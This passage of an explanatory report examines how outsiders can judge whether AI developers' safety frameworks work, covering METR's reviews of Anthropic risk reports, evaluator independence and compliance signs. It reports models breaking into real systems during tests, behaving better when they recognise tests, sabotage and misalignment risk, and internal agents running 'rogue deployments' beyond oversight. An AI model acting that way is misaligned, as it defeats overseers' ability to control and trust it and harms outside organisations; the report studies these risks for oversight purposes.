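The idea has since spread to Anthropic's policy, which includes a yearly procedural review, and to Illinois, which will require audits from 2028. The four disputes show how much such a reviewer could achieve. A reviewer could have settled the Google dispute by reading two dates. In xAI's case, the reviewer would have needed only public documents, and the power to object before the release would have been the useful one. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is harder, because an auditor who found the missing safeguards would still have had to choose between two readings of the table. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

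She also doubts that auditing is enough while companies write the standards themselves, and contrasts this with financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules, overseen by a federal regulator. The comparison is fair but limited, because accountants had long experience of misleading balance sheets and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

### Enforcement so far

After the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Prosecutors ordinarily give this answer, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether an investigation is moving slowly or was never opened.

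If a court upheld all three alleged violations over the missing tiers, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million, about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law might matter more than the fine, because customers and legislators would notice. It would also settle questions that every developer now answers for itself, such as whether a company may publish its interpretation of a clause on the same day it relies on that interpretation.

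Private groups cannot collect SB 53's fines, but in mid-November 2026 Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a general Californian statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It asks for a court order, whereas fines under SB 53 would go to the state.

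The complaint's opening argument is more about danger than broken promises. The plaintiffs describe the Hugging Face break-in, which they say OpenAI did not discover for days, and later incidents such as unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then quote the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control what they are building. If that is right, it applies equally to a developer that has followed every clause of its framework. A victory for the plaintiffs could therefore restrain the companies without establishing whether any of them had complied only on paper. The case was filed in mid-November, so none of these claims has been tested at trial.

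### Why four cases do not make a rate

Counting the disputes is a poor way to rank the companies, partly because the number of breaches depends on how the disputes are classified. A strict count includes only xAI's case, the one breach that an outsider can establish from public facts. Someone who sided with the critics in every dispute would count four, or six if each model without a tier is counted separately.

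Nobody knows what share of their commitments frontier developers have kept. The frameworks contain hundreds of commitments, but most concern internal work, and no outsider has checked whether the companies kept them. Advocacy groups also look where they expect to find broken commitments, and have little reason to publicise the ones a company kept.

Disclosure also distorts the comparison, because outsiders can find more violations at developers that publish more. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose largely because OpenAI admitted in its system card that its monitoring was inadequate and its test for autonomy weak. Suppose two developers each make 50 commitments. The first breaks five and publishes enough for outsiders to check 40 commitments, and they find four of the violations. The second breaks 20 but publishes enough to check only five commitments, and outsiders find two violations. The first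 has twice as many known violations, although the second broke four times as many commitments.

The successes are no more representative. Karnofsky describes the benefits of a kind of policy he helped design, and OpenAI chose what to publish about Astra. Both accounts concern safeguards that the company could install within months while continuing to compete, so neither shows what a developer would do if its framework required it to stop for a year.

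## What can evaluation reports and their outside reviewers reveal?

Most of what the public knows about a developer's tests comes from its own system cards and risk reports. A score in one of these documents proves little by itself. In the invented company, the model solved 62 problems whether the managers waited for the filter or released the model without one. A reader needs to know whether the managers would have acted differently if the score had been 30. Some features of a report help answer that, and outside reviewers can sometimes check information that the developer keeps private.

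### Did the tests steer the decision?

A safety threshold is only useful if the developer set it before the test. Managers who choose it after seeing a score of 62 can set the maximum safe score at 70 and conclude that the model is safe. Managers can also interpret a threshold written in words to suit the result.

The report should also identify the version that staff tested, since developers often keep training a model until shortly before release.

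Readers should check how many attempts, which tools and how much time testers gave the model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure, but ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Somebody trying to misuse the model can try as often as they like, so the second figure is closer to the real danger.

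A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged that the model was probably not doing this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could mislead, and that the answers made METR more confident in the results.

Tests can be too easy as well as too weak. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test no longer measures how dangerous the model is, and the company has to rely on its staff's judgement.

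A company that writes a report only to justify a release has little reason to include evidence against the release. Finding such evidence in a report is a good sign, though a company can also admit small faults to look candid. The evidence counts for more if it changed the company's risk rating.

The most direct evidence is a decision that the company says it based on its findings, preferably one that required a sacrifice. Anthropic says it released its Mythos 5 model in two forms because of the model's powerful abilities. The public got Fable 5, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

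The results must also exist before the decision. The date of the tests matters more than the date of the system card, because companies normally publish the card on release day. If staff use a model before its release, or the company never releases it, the date to check is when staff started using it.

| Sign | Where it was present | Where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark fixed in advance | xAI published its 50% limit on lying a week before it released Grok Code Fast 1 | Anthropic rewrote its test for doubled AI progress in July 2026, the last month its August report covers |
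| Version tested | Anthropic's August report names the models it covers, including an unreleased one | Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro for a Deep Think update that may have run on a newer model |
| Effort to draw out abilities | OpenAI answered METR's checklist for GPT-5 | OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Contrary evidence | Anthropic disclosed a gap in its weapons filters | Google reported its extra tests of Deep Think only as confirming that it was safe |
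| Named decision | OpenAI held up a large training run for Astra | xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9% |
| Timing | OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating two days before release | The public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 when staff were already using it heavily |

Anthropic and OpenAI appear in both columns, so a good sign in one report is weak evidence about the company's next one.

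### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. It deals with misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The wording had been changing for months. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. In the spring it wrote "very low, but higher than" for earlier models, and noted that it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. It still called the risk "very low" in the system card for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

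Anthropic rated the risk higher in its August report than in its February one, which counts in its favour because box-ticking seldom produces a worse rating. But neither rating has a number attached, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it would have to rise before Anthropic called it "moderate". The company also changed the category from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, so the two ratings may not describe quite the same thing.

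Anthropic built its case on eight numbered claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, for instance that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks and behave better in them. The report includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as an outside check because Claude belongs to the model family under assessment.

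ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, though Karnofsky had offered this kind of filter as an example of the old policy working. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its rating for known weapons as a result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picks out several other disclosures, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

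The effect of the new rating is harder to see. Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, its strongest model at the time, and was not slowing development broadly. A company may hold back a model because of its risks, because it is expensive to run, or because a better one is nearly ready. The danger in this category also comes largely from the company's own use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2 to write software and generate training data, so the most important decision was to let them use it. Anthropic has a review process for that step, but readers cannot tell from a decision on public release whether the process has ever stopped anything.

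In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

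Readers who saw only that METR agreed would miss the important question of whether the argument rests on safeguards or on the model's limited ability. An argument from limited ability stops working when the models improve, which Anthropic is working to make happen, while an argument from safeguards can carry over to the next model if the safeguards keep up.

### A threshold that Anthropic had plausibly crossed

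Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research at roughly double the pace of progress before AI was speeding it up. In the public version of the August report, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and said it was less confident of this than before. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models did too well for the scores to be informative.

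METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

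METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can reach well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

METR published its own estimate the same day, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

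| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving than between March 2024 and October 2025? | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's own version of a public capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
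| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the present acceleration that is due to AI | Perhaps 80%, very uncertain |

The threshold falls within nearly all of these ranges, so the data cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Whether the company must act then depends on the burden of proof. A figure of 1.97 requires action if a company must act unless it can show that it is below the threshold, but not if it must act only once it has determined that it is above. Anthropic took the first, more cautious approach with weapons safeguards in May 2025, as did OpenAI with Astra's rating. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the research threshold had not been met.

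The baseline also affects the result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. METR's baseline runs up to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted version. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, and notes that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

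Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a rival could use details of what speeds up research. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Even so, the public received a judgement on the most important threshold in Anthropic's policy without most of the evidence behind it.

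### What changed after earlier reviews

METR's reviews began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the company's summer 2025 models as practice for duties that its policy might later impose. Anthropic showed METR unredacted drafts, revised the report during the review, and published it with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own staff.

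The reviews of February's reports were more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample of 20 people was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 5% of the sample, as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

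Anthropic revised the report, and METR updated its review to match. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original review, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Keeping it available is useful because readers who saw only the corrected report would not know that an outsider had caught the miscounted answer, and Anthropic's internal checking would look better than it was.

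METR had also asked for better surveys and for other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. The private August report contained such indicators, including the one METR used to calculate the 1.97 figure. The company may have planned to add them anyway, but the change fits METR's advice.

METR's main disagreement over Opus 4.6 concerned a separate report on sabotage, meaning deliberate harm by the model itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the version of 11 February. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

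That last reason limits what these reviews can do. METR finished after Anthropic had released the model, so its doubts could improve the next report but not delay this release. The August reviews came even later, 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models they assessed.

### An incident that surfaced during record-keeping

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that it had found three break-ins. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had connected them to real systems.

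Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

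Anthropic found the fourth incident after METR asked for the records, because someone at the company then had to work out what records existed. The first search had covered only the runs that the company believed were relevant, and it was wrong about which ones were. An auditor who receives only a sample chosen by the company will not find this kind of error, but asking for everything may prompt the company to find it.

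The fourth break-in happened in January 2026. Anthropic had a record of it in its files, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they assessed Opus 4.6 in February and March. METR based its confidence partly on the absence of major incidents in public use. Its statement was still correct, because this break-in took place in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, but the episode would have been useful evidence about how the model behaved.

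The wider search is good evidence that few such cases remain, but Claude did the second stage of the review. If it tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour in other Claude models, the results would omit cases of that kind.

METR's staff have also examined the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's systems.

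### What reviewers may see and publish

A reviewer's finding is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked its publication. The terms of the October misalignment review let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. Given how critical the review was, this is decent evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress criticism then. It is weaker evidence about the general record, because outsiders cannot count the reviews a company has vetoed. If two reviews in ten are damning and the company blocks one of them, the public sees one damning review out of nine.

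METR had tried looser terms in early 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. They had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves and could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it.

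METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls, such as which redactions to dispute. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

In the autumn, companies began letting evaluators work inside them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (also noted in Boero's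 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes Apollo's pilot as a first step towards testing a developer's safety claims from inside.

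| Arrangement | What reviewers see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Strongest internal models and non-public information | No approval of the report; could redact its own information or leave silently |
| METR's misalignment review of Anthropic, 20 October | Only the internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
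| METR's research assessment of Anthropic, 5 November | Internal data, the private report and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Access similar to an employee's | No veto; can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

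Giving reviewers more access has not always left the public better informed. Reviewers who read only one document could publish everything they wrote, while those who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic had to leave out most of their best evidence. METR's right to disclose a redaction helps because readers at least know that something is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it.

### Is METR too close to the companies it reviews?

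The blogger SE Gyges, a forceful critic of these arrangements, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, citing concerns about independence, numbers and power.

Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR takes no money from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars.

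METR also has indirect financial links to Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

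METR's published terms and conduct answer some of this criticism. Testers have to run a model to test it, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data for the assessment. METR also discloses the ties that its critics cite, and its published work is the best evidence on whether they distort its judgement. In five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed every time with the company's overall rating. A captured reviewer would do that, but so would an honest one if the ratings were right. METR has also called the evidence inadequate, pointed out a miscounted answer, and reported that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. But the admissions in the pilot report suggest that friendly relations have some effect, mostly on what METR chooses not to include.

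Gyges's point about staff numbers is stronger. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. The research assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. A team of that size can examine one question well but cannot check hundreds of commitments.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff could lose their access if the company dislikes their findings. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to enter the building still depends on it for access. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a partial answer because developers will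 have to have a reviewer, though they will still choose and pay that reviewer themselves.

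## Which signs separate a paper system from a working one?

Reviewers with access to an AI company still have to know what to look for. American prosecutors have faced the same problem since at least 1999, when the Justice Department told them to consider the quality of a company's compliance programme before deciding whether to charge it with a crime. The department publishes questions for them to ask, and many would work just as well at an AI developer.

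### The prosecutors' test

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) rests on three questions: whether the company designed its programme well, whether it gave the programme enough money and authority to function, and whether the programme works in practice. The answers affect whether the company faces charges, how much it pays and whether it must accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors assess the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they make their decision, so a company can earn credit for repairs it made in between.

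When prosecutors ask about money and authority, they have to determine whether they are looking at a "paper program". Many of the points they can raise concern events, which a manual alone cannot show. They can ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, and whether it has refused those staff resources and on what grounds. They can also ask how quickly compliance staff leave, whether they can get the data they need, and whether directors ever meet them without senior managers in the room. Another question is whether the company has tested its hotline by following one report from start to finish.

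The department calls these topics "neither a checklist nor a formula" and does not weight them. It also warns that misconduct does not by itself prove that a programme failed. If the company caught the misconduct early enough to fix the problem and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the programme worked.

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced similar guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI (which it now calls "Super Intelligence"). According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors will apply the same three questions and also look at what the company allowed an AI system to do, who oversaw it and whether the controls suited the risk. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that the controls work.

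Prosecutors will also ask whether the company's records are good enough to establish what people decided and what the AI system did. They might ask whether an independent person could retrace an AI agent's actions across several systems, or whether it was reasonable to use a service that stores no prompts or outputs. These are good questions to ask a frontier developer whose staff work with its unreleased models.

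However, prosecutors ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and a developer that releases a model with a half-built filter may not have committed one. The memo creates no new legal duties, and *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of the technology. Prosecutors may also be using the test less than before. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing the AI companies. The count includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements from the previous administration, and nobody knows in how many of them prosecutors would have examined a compliance programme.

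### What critics say of the results

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, doubts that 25 years of this pressure have achieved enough. *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Martinez, 2026) cites a count of corporate penalties in which some parent companies had as many as 225 cases, each with a penalty of at least $1 million. In 2012, the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.256 billion over money laundering. About a year after that agreement expired, it agreed to pay over $100 million more to resolve fraud charges.

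Martinez also lists the largest settlement in each year from 2014 to 2024 under the American law against bribing foreign officials. It exceeded $500 million in eight of those eleven years, even though prosecutors had made such bribery a priority around 2004 and large companies had responded with anti-bribery programmes.

These figures show that serious misconduct continued, but they are a poor measure of whether the programmes worked. Fines depend on how hard prosecutors look and how large the company is, and a conglomerate with hundreds of subsidiaries will face more cases than a small firm. Nobody knows how much bribery there would have been without the programmes, and Martinez accepts that measuring the programmes' overall effect would be extraordinarily difficult.

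Martinez suggests that General Motors focused its compliance work on what the government punished and missed a risk at the centre of its business. Senior compliance officials were discussing bribery in detail while the company failed to treat its faulty ignition switches as a serious warning. The timing does not prove that the focus on bribery caused the failure, but an AI developer could make the same mistake by concentrating on the few kinds of incident that California requires it to report.

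The department's questions about events partly address Krawiec's doubt that courts and agencies can tell which programmes work. But the department gives no figures for how often companies with paper systems and companies with working ones would answer each question badly. A prosecutor needs some idea of both rates to judge how strongly an answer indicates one kind of system or the other.

### What makes a sign informative

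A sign is evidence of a paper system only if it is more common in paper systems than in working ones. If careful companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" nearly as often as careless ones, a reader learns little from finding a framework full of them, even though they look evasive.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have paper systems, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that its system is paper at 30%. Suppose also that managers have refused the risk team's request for more testers at 60% of the companies with paper systems and 20% of the others. That makes 180 companies with paper systems and 140 with working ones, so 56% of the 320 companies where managers refused have paper systems.

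Now suppose that the vague phrases appear in the frameworks of 90% of the paper companies and 75% of the working ones, or 1.2 times as often in paper systems. They would appear at 270 paper companies and 525 working ones, so finding them would only raise the chance that a company has a paper system from 30% to 34%. The table adds a good sign, and all its percentages are invented.

| Sign | Share of paper systems with it | Share of working systems with it | Chance of a paper system if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
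|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers refused the risk team more testers | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| The framework is full of vague phrases | 90% | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| The company delayed a release after a bad test result | 15% | 45% | 13% | 40% |

The last column shows that the absence of a sign can be stronger evidence than its presence. Finding vague phrases in a framework barely changes the estimate, but finding none cuts it in half, because few companies avoid them and most of those that do are serious. For delayed releases, presence is the stronger evidence. Most working systems in the example have never delayed a release, so the lack of a delay should worry an outsider only slightly.

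Features that the law requires cannot help distinguish a paper system from a working one. Every large developer in California must publish a framework, so both kinds of system will have one, and finding one leaves the estimate at 30%.

The 30% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true share. An outsider who started at 10% would reach only 25% on learning that managers had refused the testers, and one who started at 60% would reach 82%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a sign is as evidence and still disagree about the company. If they state their starting estimates, they can see whether they disagree about the sign or about the industry.

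### Several signs from one cause

In principle, a reader can combine unrelated signs by multiplying the odds of a paper system by how many times more common each sign is in paper systems than in working ones. If the odds start at 3 to 7 and an outsider finds two such signs, each three times as common in paper systems, the odds become 27 to 7, or a probability of about 79%.

Multiplying the odds for each sign can greatly overstate the chance of a paper system if the signs have the same cause. In the invented company, two people test five models. An auditor might find that they gave a model one attempt per problem, did not retest it after further training, kept thin notes and finished their report late. Understaffing could explain all four signs. But if each is three times as common in paper systems, and the auditor multiplies the starting odds of 3 to 7 by three for each sign, the result is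 odds of 243 to 7, or a 97% chance of a paper system.

But two overworked people would do all four things. If the signs always come together, the auditor has found only one sign, understaffing, and the right figure is 56%. The true figure will usually lie between the two estimates, because some understaffed teams still keep good notes. The auditor can ask how surprising each new sign is, given what they already know. Thin notes from a team known to be overworked are unsurprising, so they should add very little evidence.

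The same caution applies to the public disputes. The three OpenAI releases with no published risk tier may well reflect a single decision about how to write system cards, in which case they should count once. Articles that repeat one advocacy group's complaint add no evidence beyond the complaint.

Signs of a working safety system can share a cause. A rich company can afford to delay a release, fund safeguards early and publish long reports, so an outsider who counts all three as separate evidence may mostly be measuring its wealth.

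### Signs along the chain

The table below follows the five links used earlier: commitment, procedure, evidence, decision and effect. The "Other explanation" column gives an innocent explanation for each sign of a paper system and a less flattering one for each sign of a working system.

| Link | Sign | Suggests | Where to look | Other explanation | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
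| Commitment | The company loosens a threshold soon after a model comes close to it | Paper | Public: old and new versions of the framework | Staff found the wording ambiguous when they first had to apply it | Drafts of the change dated before the test result |
| Procedure | Managers refuse the risk team staff or computing time | Paper | Inside: budget requests | Money was short everywhere | Refusals to other teams in the same months |
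| Procedure | The list of known but unassessed risks keeps growing | Paper | Inside: the risk register | Staff have become better at spotting risks | Age of each entry, and who decided to leave it |
| Procedure | The company funds a safeguard before any model needs it | Working | Inside: budgets and hiring dates | It wanted the safeguard for commercial reasons | The reasons given in the original request |
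| Evidence | Staff tested an older version than the one released | Paper | Partly public: system card and release date | Later changes were trivial | Log of training after the test |
| Evidence | Nobody can reconstruct how a test ran or what an AI agent did | Paper | Inside: test logs and agent records | Privacy rules or contracts limited what the company could store | The reasons it recorded when it chose not to store the data |
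| Evidence | The company publishes a result that hurts it | Working | Public: system cards and risk reports | It admitted something small to look candid, or expected a leak | Earlier drafts, and any change to the risk rating |
| Decision | The company delays or restricts a release because of a test | Working | Partly public: announcements and release dates | The product was not ready anyway | Minutes that name the reason and who raised it |
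| Decision | Nobody has recorded an objection in many releases | Paper | Inside: minutes and written feedback | Teams settled problems weeks before the meeting | Messages and drafts from those weeks |
| Effect | Outsiders keep finding failures before the company does | Paper | Public: incident reports and outside research | Many more people are looking from outside | Internal alerts from before each discovery |
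| Effect | A failure returns after the company has announced a repair | Paper | Public: incident reports | The new failure looks similar but has another cause | The company's analysis of the cause, and its test of the repair |

A growing list of unassessed risks is among the most useful signs, because inquiries found unfinished analysis before both the Nimrod and Longford disasters. It is also hard to explain away once an auditor has the dates. Busy staff may explain why a new risk has waited a month, but that is a much less convincing explanation for one that has waited three years while the company released ten models.

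Four of the eleven signs are visible in public documents, two are partly visible, and five require inside access. For all eleven, the record that would settle the question is inside the company. Outsiders can therefore use public signs to revise their estimate of whether a safety system works, but they can seldom confirm the explanation for a sign.

In the invented figures, learning that a company delayed a release after a bad test lowers the estimated chance of a paper system from 30% to 13%. If an auditor then finds in the minutes that the company was short of chips and would have missed the date anyway, the delay was not a response to the test, and the auditor's estimate should return to roughly 30%. The public, unaware of the shortage, would keep its estimate at 13%.

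Refusing to show the record that would settle the question is also a sign of a paper system, but a weak one, because lawyers advise careful companies to refuse too. The sign is stronger if the company has already shown reviewers similar records that were flattering.

Some signs are especially valuable because the company cannot choose when they appear. Martinez describes how President Trump ordered a retreat from enforcing the foreign bribery law in February 2025. Companies that had built their anti-bribery programmes to satisfy prosecutors then had reason to wonder whether to go on paying for them, while companies that had assessed their own exposure to bribery had, in theory, no reason to change anything. If Congress ever overrode the state AI laws, outsiders could similarly watch which developers kept testing and publishing as before. This would not be conclusive, since a developer might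 carry on only because it expected the laws to return. A company might likewise keep its anti-bribery programme because the law is still in force and prosecutors could revive old cases.

### When companies know the list

Publishing a list of signs also shows companies what to imitate. The Justice Department's questions are public, and large law firms have practice groups that help clients build compliance programmes. A company could use the questions to find its own weaknesses, or it could prepare a good answer to each one and change nothing else.

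A sign loses its value as companies with paper systems learn to imitate it, because it then appears about as often in paper systems as in working ones. In the invented figures, 15% of paper companies and 45% of working ones had delayed a release after a bad test. Suppose paper companies learn that auditors count delays in a company's favor, and start announcing launch dates a week earlier than they really plan. If 40% of them can then point to a delay, learning that a company delayed a release lowers the chance that its system is a paper one only from 30% to 28%.

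Some signs are much easier to fake than others. A manager can quickly add an objection to the minutes, and a risk committee can hold extra meetings with nothing to discuss. But a company that holds back a finished model for two months while engineers rebuild a filter gives up just as much whatever its motive, and it protects the public during the delay. Auditors should therefore give most weight to signs that a company can produce only by doing the work or giving up something valuable.

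Publishing a list of signs can also harm companies whose safety systems work. A good risk team that settles problems early may find that its minutes record suspiciously little disagreement and begin to stage disagreements for the auditor, which takes time away from testing.

One partial answer is to publish the general standard but not the particular items that an auditor will examine each year. The company then has to keep everything in order or guess what will be checked. In law, it would be unfair to punish a company for failing a standard that nobody had told it about, so only the choice of items should be secret.

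**Surprise checks.** A reviewer could arrive without notice the day before a release, ask which version is going out and rerun part of the test. Suppose the invented company's score sheet shows 41 of 100 problems solved because staff allowed only one attempt at each, and a proper test would show 62. If the reviewer reruns 20 problems properly, the model should solve about 12, compared with about eight if 41 were the right score. A gap of four can arise by chance, so the reviewer would have to follow up with a full test, but the score sheet would already look doubtful. The reviewer could also send a trial complaint through the company's anonymous channel and see where it goes, adapting the Justice Department's suggestion about hotlines for use by outsiders.

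Almost nobody has the power to carry out a surprise check on an AI developer. Even the European AI Office has to request access, which gives the company warning. Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could come closest, but they are there by permission. A surprise check also covers only one day. Staff will soon learn that reviewers turn up just before releases, and may take less care with a model that the company uses only internally.

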